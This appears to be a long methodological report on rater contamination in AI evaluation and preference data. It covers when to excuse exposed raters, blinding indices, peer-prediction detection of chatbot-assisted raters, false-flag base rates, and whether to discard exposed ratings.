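A rater who wrote a question should not grade the answers to it, because she knows which answer she had in mind and may mark down a good one that she didn't foresee. She can still grade answers to everyone else's questions. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration's non-binding guidance on testing software that marks possible abnormalities on scans, similarly advises companies that clinicians who help to establish the correct diagnosis should not also read the scans in the main test.

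The answer is different if the protocol gives every grader the author's notes, as *sudo L7* does. The author then has no forbidden information and may well be the best-informed grader available. She could still be biased toward her own solution, so it would be sensible to have a second person check her grades.

A rater who saw the same prompt last month can still rate it if she saw only the prompt. If she has already compared the same two responses, the manager should give the item to someone else if the project needs a fresh opinion. If she saw the expected answer, she is in the same position as the rater in the medical example, and the manager should excuse her from that item. The manager should ideally ask her about any earlier exposure before she rates the item, while it can still go to someone else.

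An employee who recognises the house model's style can tell which model wrote the response. Many ordinary users could too, but they don't have a job or shares that depend on the result. The manager should take the employee off every comparison that includes the house model. If she were excused from only the items she recognises, she would be left with the responses that sound least like the house model, and those may be better or worse than its usual work.

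A freelancer who recognises the same style is a harder case. She has little stake in which model wins, and excusing everyone like her would leave a panel of people who rarely use chatbots. It makes more sense to keep her and ask, after each rating, which model she thinks wrote each response. An analyst can then check whether her preferences follow her guesses.

### Excusing a rater from single items

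An honest rater should usually be excused from only the affected items. This removes the problem and keeps the rest of her work, but the manager has to know which items are affected. The rater in the medical example found 25 familiar questions by looking back through her work. It would be better to compare the earlier project's questions with the current 400 and excuse her from every match, because a question she no longer recognises may still have shaped her idea of a good answer.

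Excusing a rater from the affected items doesn't work when the rater's knowledge applies to nearly every item, as the employee's does. It also doesn't work when every available rater has seen the same material, since excusing them all would leave nobody to do the work.

### Waiting until she forgets

Radiologists often have to read the same scans twice, once with the help of software and once without. The FDA recommends leaving at least four weeks between the two sessions so the radiologists don't remember the scans. It says a longer gap may be better and asks companies that choose a different gap to justify it with data.

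The guidance also describes a way to cancel out differences between sessions. In the first session, the radiologists read half the scans with the software and the other half without it. In the second, they swap the halves. If they are more tired in the second session, the fatigue affects readings with and without the software equally.

The FDA doesn't explain how it chose four weeks, and the figure may not suit text. Normal scans look much alike, but a rater could remember a strange prompt for months. Chandler and colleagues found weaker effects in participants who returned after gaps of up to a month, so a month may not be long enough.

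Waiting also doesn't help if the rater still has the answer sheet on her laptop or sees the same writing style every day, and many projects can't wait a month. In the medical example, a new rater could judge the 25 questions in an afternoon. A waiting period is more useful when experts are scarce or when a developer plans to repeat an evaluation with the same people.

The FDA is stricter when companies want to reuse the same scans in a new study. It recommends new readers for each study and a small, fixed limit on how often any scan can be used. Developers who test every new model on the same questions have a similar problem, and new raters are safer than returning raters who have had a few weeks off.

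If a developer knows in advance that raters will see a model's verdict, it can collect their own judgements first, as *PrivacyAlign* and some radiology studies did. The FDA warns that a radiologist who knows she will get help from software later may report fewer abnormalities in her first reading, which would make the software look more useful than it is. It suggests randomly choosing some scans that she will read only without the software, and telling her which ones only after her first reading. A rating project could do the same, so that raters have a reason to take every first judgement seriously.

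### Telling her to disregard it

Asking a rater to ignore what she saw is the easiest remedy and probably the least reliable. The best evidence comes from research on juries. When a witness mentions something the jury shouldn't have heard, such as an old conviction, the judge usually tells jurors to disregard it.

*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts in the direction it pointed, and instructing jurors to disregard it did not fully remove the effect. *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* (2025), an article for trial lawyers, quotes the 2006 paper's conclusion that the remaining effect was small but "quite robust". The article grew out of a legal brief that argued against relying on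 such instructions, but the passage it quotes is fairly moderate.

The judge's explanation seems to matter. Evidence against the defendant kept more of its influence on jurors when the judge gave no reason for excluding it or said it had been obtained illegally. Jurors may think that illegally obtained evidence is still true.

In a more recent experiment, *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024), 624 people read about a killing in a bar fight and decided whether the defendant was guilty. Some of them learned about an old conviction of his, with or without an instruction to disregard it. The instruction made no significant difference. But this result adds less than it first appears to, because the old conviction had no detectable effect even on people who received no instruction, so there was little for the instruction to remove.

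Sandberg and colleagues also tried adding four measures to the instruction. The defence lawyer questioned why the prosecution had brought up the conviction, and the judge explained why old convictions are less relevant. Participants promised at the start to disregard inadmissible evidence, and advised future jurors on how to do so.

The odds of a guilty verdict were 1.47 times as high with the instruction alone as with the full package. That result was barely significant on a one-tailed test (p = 0.049), which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test gives a p-value of about 0.10, and a comparison of all four groups in the experiment found no significant difference (p = 0.37). An earlier study of 322 people found a difference in the same direction, but there too the measures had a detectable effect only when all four were combined. Something similar would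 be worth testing on raters, but the evidence is not yet strong enough to rely on it.

An answer sheet may be even harder for a rater to ignore than an old conviction is for a juror, because the sheet is probably correct. If every available expert has seen it and the manager has to rely on telling them to ignore it, the jury research suggests that the manager should explain why. "We want to know whether this answer would convince a doctor who hasn't seen the sheet" is likely to work better than "the protocol forbids it". The manager should speak only to the people who have seen the sheet, because a general announcement would reveal its existence to the other raters.

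### What excusing people costs

Some raters are much harder to replace than others. Sandberg and colleagues barred everyone in their first study from the second, and still recruited 624 people through a commercial survey panel. In TasteVal, a single attempt by a human expert cost $9,123 on average, including pay and computing time. Excusing an expert there could also make the models look better, because the human baseline is the best attempt on each task, and removing an attempt can lower that baseline but can't raise it.

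Excusing people can also change whose opinion the project measures. If Haverals and Martin had excused everyone who knew Queneau's book, GPT-4's share of the choices made without labels would have risen from 55.3% to 57.7%. Which figure is right depends on whether they wanted the views of readers in general or only those of people new to the book. The FDA has a related concern that results from a panel of radiologists from a single clinic may not apply to other radiologists.

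When deciding whether to excuse a rater, managers are most likely to overlook the effect on candour. The manager in the medical example knew about the answer sheet only because the rater mentioned it. Suppose the rater earns $4 per item and has 280 items left, worth $1,120. If the company removes everyone who admits to exposure, telling the manager costs her $1,120. If she keeps quiet, she loses at most $1,120 if the company finds out and nothing if it doesn't. On money alone, she should keep quiet unless she is certain the company will find out.

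Now suppose the company excuses her only from the items she recognises. She recognised 25 of the first 120, so she might recognise about 58 of the remaining 280. Losing those would cost her $232, and she would gain by keeping quiet only if the chance of discovery were below about 21%. If the company replaces them with 58 other items, she loses no money by telling the truth.

Giving her replacement work is better than paying her for items she doesn't rate, because paying for unrated items would encourage raters to claim that they recognise things. The company should also let her keep her pay for the 25 items she has already rated. Money is not the only motive, since some raters will report a problem even when they lose pay by doing so, and others will stay silent to avoid an awkward conversation.

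### Contractors removed for using AI

Companies are much less forgiving of raters who secretly use AI. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article on the technology news site 404 Media, draws on internal documents and interviews with three anonymous contractors who work on OpenAI projects. Two of them said companies had dismissed people for using AI. One contractor called using AI the surest way to get thrown off a project and said many people had been caught, but that is one person's impression.

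Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which hires experts for AI training work. Mercor told 404 Media that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

A chatbot's verdict clearly fails the test for acceptable knowledge, because it concerns the particular item, an independent human judge wouldn't have it, and people often adopt such verdicts even when the chatbot is wrong. That justifies taking the contractor off the affected items. Removing her from the whole project is justified because the company doesn't know which items those are. The rater in the medical example listed her 25 questions, but the company would have little reason to believe a similar list from a contractor who has been hiding her use of a chatbot.

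This reasoning supports a milder response when a contractor comes forward on her own. Mercor's statement doesn't distinguish between contractors who come forward and those who are caught. If a contractor expects to be dismissed either way, she has no financial reason to admit that she once asked a chatbot about a difficult item.

Another contractor Cox interviewed, who had worked on models for various AI companies, sometimes chose responses at random and sometimes deliberately picked the worst one, in order to sabotage the training. No test based on what a rater knows would catch this, because neither behavior requires forbidden information.

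The internal documents also describe how contractors should review one another's work. Reviewers must not use AI detectors such as GPTZero, on the grounds that they are unreliable. They can't use AI themselves, even for translation or grammar. According to Cox, they look for signs such as repetitive wording, too many em dashes and very fast work, and they are told to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. They must not tell a contractor why they suspect her of using AI, because that would make it easier to hide in future.

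There is a good argument for this secrecy, which is that the signs are easy to remove once people know about them. A contractor can delete the em dashes from a chatbot's text, or leave the page open for ten minutes before submitting it. Reviewers would then catch only careless contractors, and more chatbot text would pass as human work. Some of the projects have more than ten thousand contractors, so an explanation given to one could spread quickly.

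But innocent people can show any of these signs too. Some people like em dashes, an expert may work fast because she knows the subject, and someone writing in her second language may repeat words. A contractor can't explain this unless she knows what the reviewer noticed. One contractor, who admitted using AI, showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter. It mentioned only problems with the "authenticity" of the work, which would give a wrongly accused person almost nothing to respond to.

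Secrecy can also hide reviewers' mistakes from the company. If a reviewer wrongly treats fast work as proof of AI use, and nobody she accuses hears why, she may keep removing fast experts. The company loses good raters and gets no complaints that would alert it to the problem. The ban on detectors prevents one kind of error but leaves the decision to human judgement, which can also be wrong.

The company can tell the contractor which items are in question without revealing the clues that made it suspicious. It can also ask her to rate a few new items on a video call, and have a second reviewer examine the original work without knowing what the first one concluded. Asking her to rate new items is more useful than asking her to defend her old choices, since a person can easily invent reasons for a verdict that came from a chatbot. All this might take an hour per case, which seems worthwhile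 when the company may otherwise dismiss someone for having written quickly.

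## How is contamination detected?

Fast work is weak evidence that a rater used a chatbot. A record that a rater opened last year's answer sheet is strong evidence of exposure, but it doesn't show whether the sheet changed any of their ratings. The other methods fall between these two in strength, and some can detect a problem in a group of raters without identifying who is responsible.

### Logs of who saw what

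If both projects in the medical example had kept a log of who opened which item, the manager could compare the two logs instead of relying on the rater's memory. An exact text search would miss reworded questions, so the manager should also look for close paraphrases.

A useful log entry includes the rater, the item and its version, the time, and everything else on the screen. If the log contains only the rater's final choice, nobody can later tell whether the page showed the models' names that day.

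Logs cover only the company's own platform. A rater can discuss a question with a colleague, read a published benchmark at home or ask a chatbot on her phone without leaving a trace in the logs. So although a match is good evidence of exposure, a rater with no match may still have been exposed.

Many datasets don't come with these records. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, analysts typically get the prompts, the responses and the raters' choices, often with timestamps and sometimes with rater IDs, but usually not a history of what each rater had seen before. This describes the data available for outside analysis, so the companies themselves may have more.

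### Asking the raters

Asking raters is the simplest way to find out about exposure outside the platform, but they have reasons to keep quiet. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence on how many keep quiet. It appeared in a journal in 2025, but its data come from July 2023.

The researchers asked 720 people on Prolific to summarise a medical abstract in at least 100 words. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of instructions and obstacles. The instructions either didn't mention AI, asked for a summary "in your own words", or directly asked people not to use AI. The page either had no obstacle, showed the abstract as an image, or disabled copying and pasting.

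Afterwards they asked everyone whether they had used AI, and promised that the answer would not affect their pay or account. They also estimated AI use from the summaries, with a classifier they had trained to tell human summaries from ChatGPT's.

| Measures against AI use | Use estimated from the text | Use admitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 15.8% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Abstract shown as an image | 21.5% | 10.4% |
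| Direct request and image | 15.9% | 6.6% |

On its own, the direct request made little difference to estimated use, but the share of people who admitted to AI use fell from 15.8% to 3.0%. The request may mostly have made people less willing to admit using AI. The evidence for this is thin because each group had only about 80 people. Also, among those who couldn't copy and paste, admissions were higher with the request (9.1%) than without it (4.9%).

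There is better evidence that many people lie about using AI. The researchers identified 31 people whose AI use was close to certain, either because they had finished impossibly fast or because their text contained traces of the ChatGPT website. Only 11 of them admitted it, despite a promise that they would face no consequences. A company that dismisses people for using AI should expect even fewer admissions. However, 31 of the remaining 689 people admitted to AI use that those signs had not revealed.

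A rater's admission of exposure is therefore much stronger evidence than a denial, provided she gains nothing by claiming exposure. Asking her before she rates an item also makes it easier to answer honestly, because she has less to remember and risks less by admitting exposure.

### Asking raters to guess the model

A company can test its blinding by asking raters which model they think wrote each response. Clinical researchers ask patients and assessors a similar question about treatments, although most trials never check, according to *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*. Many of those that do use an index that the biostatistician Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed in 2004:

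$$\text{Bang's index} = \frac{\text{right guesses} - \text{wrong guesses}}{\text{everyone asked}}$$

Suppose 100 raters each read a response by chatbot A and say who they think wrote it. If 60 are right, 20 are wrong and 20 say "don't know", the index is (60 − 20)/100 = 0.40. It would be 0 if right and wrong guesses were equal in number, 1 if everyone were right and −1 if everyone were wrong.

With 100 raters, an estimate of 0.40 has a 95% interval of about 0.24 to 0.56. Researchers often treat values between −0.2 and 0.2 as successful blinding, and some use 0.3 instead. In *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025) call these cut-offs ad hoc and recommend giving more weight to the estimate and its interval.

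The index has to be calculated separately for each model. In an acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalysed, nearly all the patients assumed that they were getting the real treatment. All 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed correctly, for an index of 1, while 19 of the 21 who had sham acupuncture also thought it was real, for an index of −0.81. The first index alone would have suggested a complete failure of blinding. Raters who assume that every response comes from the best-known chatbot would produce the same pattern.

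*Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) applied the index to people checking AI output. Cardiologists reviewed 3,495 heart scans, each with a first estimate of how much blood the heart pumps per beat. Either an AI or a sonographer (an ultrasound specialist) had made that estimate. The cardiologists guessed its source correctly 1,130 times and wrongly 845 times, and were unsure 1,520 times. The index was 0.07 for the AI's estimates and 0.09 for the sonographers'. The paper reports these two figures the other way round, but its own counts give the order used here.

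The cardiologists changed the AI's estimates by 3.6 percentage points on average when they thought an AI had made them, and by 3.4 points when they thought a sonographer had. So their belief about the source seems to have mattered little. When they were unsure, they changed the AI's estimates by only 1.9 points. One plausible explanation is that making a large correction gave them a reason to form an opinion about who had made the mistake.

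Raters' guesses about which model wrote a response may partly depend on which response they prefer, which makes the index harder to interpret for AI ratings. Suppose raters believe that chatbot A is the better model, and always guess that A wrote the response they prefer. If they prefer A's response in 70 pairs out of 100, they will guess right 70 times and wrong 30 times. The index is again 0.40, although nobody has seen a model's name or recognised its style, so a high index doesn't prove a leak. *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?*, a study of acupuncture trials, makes a similar distinction, using "unblinded" to mean only that people guessed right more often.

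Raters who correctly guess which response came from chatbot A may be going by its quality or by some other clue. A company can check by looking at pairs where a second, blinded panel preferred chatbot B's response. Raters who go by quality should usually guess wrong on those pairs. If the raters still guess right, they have some other clue, such as A's writing style or a file name that someone forgot to remove.

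Researchers can also ask raters to explain their guesses, as Boulind, Avery and colleagues (2011) did with surgical patients in *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test*. "It called itself Grok" and "it was the better answer" would lead to very different investigations. Boulind and colleagues also pressed patients who said "don't know" to make a guess. Pressing is useful because "don't know" may express caution rather than ignorance, an argument that *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* attributes to Bang and colleagues. In the example with 100 raters, the index would rise from 0.40 to 0.60 if all 20 undecided raters guessed right when pressed, and stay at 0.40 if they split evenly.

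### Repeating items

Showing a rater the same pair twice, with the order of the responses reversed, is a good way to catch someone who clicks at random or always picks the first response. It won't catch a rater who uses an answer sheet or remembers her first choice, since she will choose the same response both times.

Inconsistent judgements don't prove contamination. In about half of the scans in He and colleagues' study, the cardiologist's final figure differed by more than 5 percentage points from the figure a cardiologist reported when the scan was first made. A company needs to know how often uncontaminated judgements change before it can treat changes as suspicious.

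Comparing the exposed rater with other people who judged the same items is usually more informative. The rater in the medical example chose chatbot A on 20 of her 25 familiar questions, or 80%. Suppose the two other raters on those questions chose A 30 times out of 50, or 60%. The margin of error on this 20-point gap is about 21 points, so the gap could be due to chance. With 100 familiar questions and the same percentages, the margin would be about 10 points, and the gap would be hard to attribute to chance.

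The company could also alter an item so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. If the answer on the old sheet was a certain drug, the company could add to the question that the patient is allergic to it. A rater who still prefers the response recommending that drug may be following the sheet or may have read carelessly, so raters who never saw the sheet should get the altered question too, for comparison.

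### Agreement that a chatbot can't explain

If several raters secretly use the same chatbot, their answers will agree, and a quality check based on agreement will make them look like excellent raters. *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang et al., 2025) proposes a way to avoid this problem. It builds on *peer prediction*, a family of methods that score people by comparing their answers with other people's when nobody knows the correct answers.

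The method works as follows:

1. The company has a chatbot answer the same items, or a sample of them, and groups the items by its answer. One group might contain every pair where the chatbot prefers response A.
2. It works out which combinations of answers count as agreement. When there are only two possible answers, this normally just means the same answer. On a longer scale, two answers count as agreement if raters give them together on the same item more often than chance would predict within that group.
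3. For each item a rater judged, it picks another rater at random who judged the same item, and adds a point if the two agree.
4. It then picks a different item from the same group that the second rater also judged, and subtracts a point if the first rater's answer agrees with the second rater's answer to that other item.
5. It averages the results within each group and combines the groups in proportion to their size.

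The subtraction in step 4 removes the advantage of copying. Suppose the chatbot prefers A on 100 pairs, but B is better on 30 of them, and honest raters pick the better response 90% of the time. Two honest raters agree 82% of the time on the same pair and 55% of the time across two different pairs from the group. An honest rater's average score is the difference, about 0.27.

A rater who copies the chatbot picks A on all of these pairs. An honest rater picks A on 66% of them, so the copier agrees with her 66% of the time whether they rate the same pair or different ones. The copier's score is therefore 0. Two copiers agree 100% of the time in both comparisons and also score 0, although a simple agreement check would rank them above the honest raters.

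The method assumes that the items are similar enough to treat as interchangeable, that more than one person judges each of them, and that human judgement is the standard the company wants. Beyond that, it depends on how well the company's chatbot matches the ones that raters use. Zhang and colleagues prove that no form of cheating can raise a rater's score by more than a small error if two further conditions approximately hold. First, once the company's chatbot answer is known, a cheater's chatbot answer must give no further information about the truth. Second, once both the company's chatbot answer and the truth are known, a cheater's chatbot answer must give no further information about other cheaters' chatbot answers.

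These conditions failed in their tests. Even when all the answers came from the same model, separate answers shared something that the company's sample didn't capture. They therefore propose a weaker condition, that two honest raters must have more in common, beyond what the company's chatbot answers capture, than two chatbots do or than a chatbot and a human do. This covers simple cheating, such as copying or guessing on some items and working honestly on the rest, but not a rater who forms her own view and then blends it with the chatbot's.

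The weaker condition generally held when the company and the cheater used the same model. In comparisons of two chatbots with two humans, the only exception was GPT-4 on preference pairs, the most relevant data for RLHF. Two GPT-4 answers scored 0.256 on the paper's measure of shared information, compared with 0.225 for two human answers.

Detection was tested on datasets of real ratings in which some raters were replaced with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% of the raters copied GPT-4, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% mostly gave the most common answer. The preference dataset had 10,461 comparisons between two AI responses, each judged by two ordinary raters and two experts. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen real rater scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

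| Task | Simple agreement | Agreement beyond chance | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preference pairs | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The new method barely improved on agreement beyond chance for comments, but it was much better and more reliable for preference pairs. In the worst tenth of preference-pair trials, its AUC was 0.77 or lower, while the older methods' AUCs fell below 0.5, meaning that they ranked cheaters above real raters.

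These results are encouraging, but real cheaters may be harder to catch than the simulated ones, who copied GPT-4 on every item. Some of the "real" raters may also have used AI, which would make the method look worse than it is. The GPT-4 exception suggests that the method could fail if copiers became common enough to be compared mostly with one another. This didn't happen in the tests because at most a fifth of raters copied GPT-4. All five models tested are also old now. If newer models judge better than people do, the remaining agreement between people may reflect shared mistakes, which the method would reward.

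A company that doesn't know which chatbot its raters use can repeat the calculation with several candidates and take each rater's lowest score. Copying from a leaked answer sheet should be easier to detect, because the company has the exact sheet and can use it in place of the chatbot's answers. Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

### A proposal for detecting stress

Some influences affect a whole workforce but can't be reproduced the way a chatbot's answers can. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stress is one, hypothesising that raters who spend weeks reading about abuse or suicide start to prefer responses that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. Stress could push many ratings in one direction, as contamination can, but it isn't contamination as defined here because it gives raters no forbidden information.

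In one illustration, 20% of ratings come from raters under strain, and the strain makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to prefer the comforting response. This shifts the overall preference toward that response by 3 percentage points, however many ratings the company collects. Checking a reward model against more ratings from the same workforce would not reveal the problem, because those ratings would have the same bias.

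One paper proposes auditing finished models for signs that stressed raters influenced them. An auditor would give each model 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral topics and borderline safety cases, and measure how quickly and strongly it comforts the user. The paper acknowledges that the audit could not show that stressed raters were the cause, because a developer might have wanted the model to be comforting. A direct test would check whether a rater's preferences change as exposure to distressing material builds up, but this requires exposure histories, which are usually missing. The paper reports no data from raters.

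### Timing and writing style

Some timing evidence is nearly conclusive. Veselovsky and colleagues flagged anyone who finished in less time than it would take to read the abstract at 400 words a minute and type the summary at 80. They also flagged pasted text that ended in four blank lines, which the ChatGPT website added when users copied an answer in a certain way. These signs produce few false alarms, but they flagged only 31 of 720 people, about 4%, while the classifier's estimates average about 22% across the nine groups.

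Ordinary differences in speed are much less useful. People who admitted using AI spent 21.9% less time on the task, but Veselovsky and colleagues found no significant difference in time when the page made copying difficult. For ratings, speed is better evidence of carelessness than of AI use. A rater who compares two 400-word responses in ten seconds hasn't read them, but she may not have used a chatbot either.

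Writing style can help detect contamination only when raters explain their choices in writing, because a choice between A and B has no style. Even then, style is more useful for measuring AI use across a group than for judging whether one person used AI. In a separate experiment without measures against AI use, the researchers' own classifier marked 33.3% of summaries as AI-written, and the commercial detector GPTZero marked 28.5%. But the two detectors disagreed on about one in seven of the 720 summaries, which supports the ban on contractors using AI detectors when they review one another's work.

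### How common is AI use?

Veselovsky and colleagues estimate that about 30% of people used AI for the summaries when nothing discouraged them. The estimates were 33–35% in the first experiment, which had 161 people in the published version, and 27.6% for the unrestricted group in the second. Asking people not to use AI and also making it harder to use reduced the estimate to about 16%.

The 30% estimate comes from a summarisation task, which the researchers chose because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, so a company should not assume the same rate among its own raters. Writing 100 words takes several minutes, so a chatbot saves a lot of work. Choosing between two short responses takes one click, and pasting both into a chatbot could easily take longer than reading them. The temptation to use a chatbot is probably greater when the responses are long and technical, or when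 the rater has to write a justification.

The figures are also old. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk et al., 2026), a survey of researchers, cites a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used AI for open-ended questions. The true share may have been higher, since many people don't admit it. AI use in general has kept growing. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) cites surveys in which 40% of the British public had used a language model in 2025 and 58% in 2026, although different organisations ran the two surveys.

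The obstacles have probably become less effective too, because current chatbots can read an image of a page. These estimates all concern writing or general use. There seems to be no comparable estimate for people who only choose between two responses, and their rate could be well below 30% or above it.

### Why many flagged raters are innocent

A company needs to know roughly how common contamination is before it can interpret any of these checks. Suppose it has 1,000 raters, 100 of them contaminated, and uses a check that catches 80% of the contaminated raters and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

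| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not contaminated | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

When 100 of the 1,000 raters are contaminated, the check flags 125 people, of whom 45 (36%) are uncontaminated, and misses 20 who are contaminated. If only 20 raters were contaminated, it would flag 16 of them and 49 uncontaminated raters, so three-quarters of the flags would be mistakes. If 300 were contaminated, only 13% of the flags would be mistakes.

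This check is better than any that Zhang and colleagues tested. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of contaminated raters while wrongly flagging 5% of innocent ones requires an AUC of about 0.96. Their method's AUC of 0.85 on preference pairs would catch only about 43% at the same false-alarm rate. The company would then flag 43 contaminated raters and 45 innocent ones, so a flagged rater would be about as likely to be innocent as contaminated.

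The same imperfect check can still measure the size of the problem quite well. It flagged 12.5% of raters. If the company knows the check's two error rates, it can work backwards:

$$\frac{0.125 - 0.05}{0.80 - 0.05} = 0.10$$

This recovers the true share of 10% without identifying any contaminated raters. Veselovsky and colleagues made a similar correction to one of their estimates. The error rates are hard to know, but the company can estimate them by running the check on people who rate under supervision and on others it has asked to use a chatbot.

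To decide about individuals, the company needs a second check. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, it will flag 64 of the 80 contaminated raters and about 2 of the 45 innocent ones. However, 36 contaminated raters will now go undetected instead of 20. If both checks depend on speed, a fast expert who fails the first will probably also fail the second. A log, or new items rated on a video call, would therefore be a much better second check than another measure of speed.

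## Should the ratings already given be discarded?

A company that has identified its exposed raters still has their ratings on file. Laboratories publish very little about what they do with such ratings. The closest thing to a record of ordinary practice is a survey of 155 researchers that Velutharambath and colleagues conducted between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had used crowdsourcing platforms to collect written answers, 44 had come across answers they took to be AI-written.

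Of the 44 researchers, 56.8% excluded the answers, 27.3% kept them with a flag, 25.0% analysed them separately, and 13.6% kept them and treated them like any others. Researchers could choose more than one option. When it came to the workers, 38.6% of researchers rejected submissions and 38.6% blocked people. Seven researchers (15.9%) reported or flagged a worker on the platform, seven withheld pay, and seven confronted the worker, while 29.5% took no action.

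Many of these decisions were based on impressions. Twenty-eight of the 44 cited an AI-like writing style, 28 cited unusually fast work, and only nine cited a worker's admission of using AI. Some of the excluded answers therefore probably came from people who wrote them without AI.

The survey covers written answers rather than ratings, and researchers who worry about AI use were probably more likely to respond. It suggests that exclusion is the usual reaction, but not that exclusion makes results more accurate.

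### What discarding does to a result

Suppose raters make 1,000 comparisons between responses from chatbots A and B, and choose A in 580. The company then finds that a faulty page showed some raters which chatbot wrote each response. These raters gave 200 of the ratings and chose A 150 times.

| Ratings counted | Wins for A | A's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 580 | 58.0% | 54.9–61.1% |
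| The 200 from exposed raters | 150 | 75.0% | 69.0–81.0% |
| The other 800 | 430 | 53.75% | 50.3–57.2% |

Leaving out a fifth of the ratings cuts A's lead over an even split from 8 points to 3.75. A is still ahead, but the interval now almost reaches 50%. If the company makes chatbot A, it has a motive to decide that the leak was harmless.

Discarding ratings only means leaving them out of the calculation. The company should keep the 200 rows and flag them, because it may later learn that the page worked properly for some of those raters. Outsiders also can't check the exclusion if the company has deleted the data.

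### When discarding reduces the error

Keeping the exposed ratings biases the result, while discarding them makes it less precise. To compare these effects, let $c$ be the share of ratings from exposed raters, $d$ the average shift exposure causes in those ratings, $s$ the standard deviation of a single rating, and $n$ the total number of ratings.

If the company keeps everything, exposure moves the overall average by $cd$, and chance adds a variance of $s^2/n$. The expected squared error is

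$$E_{\text{keep}} = c^2d^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

If it discards the exposed ratings, the bias disappears, but only $n(1-c)$ ratings remain:

$$E_{\text{discard}} = \frac{s^2}{n(1-c)}$$

The second error is smaller than the first when

$$d > \frac{s}{\sqrt{n\,c\,(1-c)}}$$

For a win-or-lose result near an even split, $s$ is about 0.5. If a fifth of the ratings are exposed, the threshold is about 4 percentage points with 1,000 ratings and 12.5 points with 100.

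| Total ratings | 5% exposed | 20% exposed | 50% exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.9 points | 12.5 points | 10.0 points |
| 1,000 | 7.3 points | 4.0 points | 3.2 points |
| 10,000 | 2.3 points | 1.3 points | 1.0 point |

The threshold falls as a project grows, because extra ratings reduce chance error but not bias. It is higher when few ratings come from exposed raters, but then the decision hardly matters, because so few ratings can't move the average far. The rater in the medical example gave 25 affected ratings out of 1,200, which puts the threshold at about 10 points. Discarding them moved chatbot A's win rate by only half a point.

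The threshold equals the standard error of the gap between exposed and unexposed raters. A statistically significant gap normally has to be about twice that size, so a company that waits for one will keep many ratings it should discard. Suppose exposure shifts ratings by 6 points in a project with 1,000 ratings, a fifth of them exposed. Discarding the exposed ratings is the better choice, but a significance test would detect the shift only about a third of the time.

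Wrongly keeping the ratings can also add much more error than wrongly discarding them. If exposure had no effect, discarding 200 of 1,000 ratings raises the typical error from 1.6 points to 1.8. If exposure shifted the ratings by 21 points, the whole gap in the example, keeping them produces a typical error of 4.5 points. Discarding is therefore a sensible default for a large project with a minority of ratings exposed. It is a worse default for a small expert panel, or when most of the ratings are exposed, since discarding 80% of all ratings more than doubles the chance error.

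Ideally, the company estimates $d$ from a source other than the ratings in dispute. True author labels shifted choices by 7.5 points in Haverals and Martin's experiment. If the same shift applied to a project with a fifth of its ratings exposed, discarding the exposed ratings would be better than keeping them once the project had more than about 280 ratings.

The formula treats all ratings as independent, but ratings from the same person tend to be similar. Suppose 20 raters gave 50 ratings each, four of the raters were exposed, and the raters' individual win rates for A have a standard deviation of 10 points. The threshold then rises from 4 points to about 7, because four people can easily differ from the other 16 by chance.

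### When the exposed raters were different to begin with

The most important assumption in this calculation is that, without the exposure, the people removed would have rated like the people who stay. Let $e$ be the gap there would have been between the two groups' ratings without the exposure. If the company wants the opinion of the whole panel, discarding produces an error of $ce$, while keeping everything produces an error of $cd$. Apart from chance error, discarding helps only if the exposure moved the ratings by more than the two groups would have differed without it.

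The company can see only the total gap, $d + e$, which is about 21 points in the example. If all of it came from the exposure, 53.75% is the best estimate. But suppose the faulty page went mainly to the most experienced raters, who would have chosen A 70% of the time without seeing any names. The panel's true preference would then be 57%. Keeping all the ratings would miss that figure by 1 point, and discarding the exposed ones would miss it by more than 3.

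Research on inconsistent raters gives some idea of how much this can matter, although those raters had no forbidden information. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used these ratings to measure how much each person's scores varied among prompts on the same theme, such as privacy, compared with random selections of that person's scores. They treated high variation as a sign that the person had no stable opinion.

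Filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority label of harmful or not harmful on 18.6% of prompts, because those raters also judged content to be less harmful. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. A company that filtered its safety ratings this way would end up with a stricter standard without deciding to.

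Comparing the backgrounds of the people kept and the people removed would not have revealed the problem, because age, education, income, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

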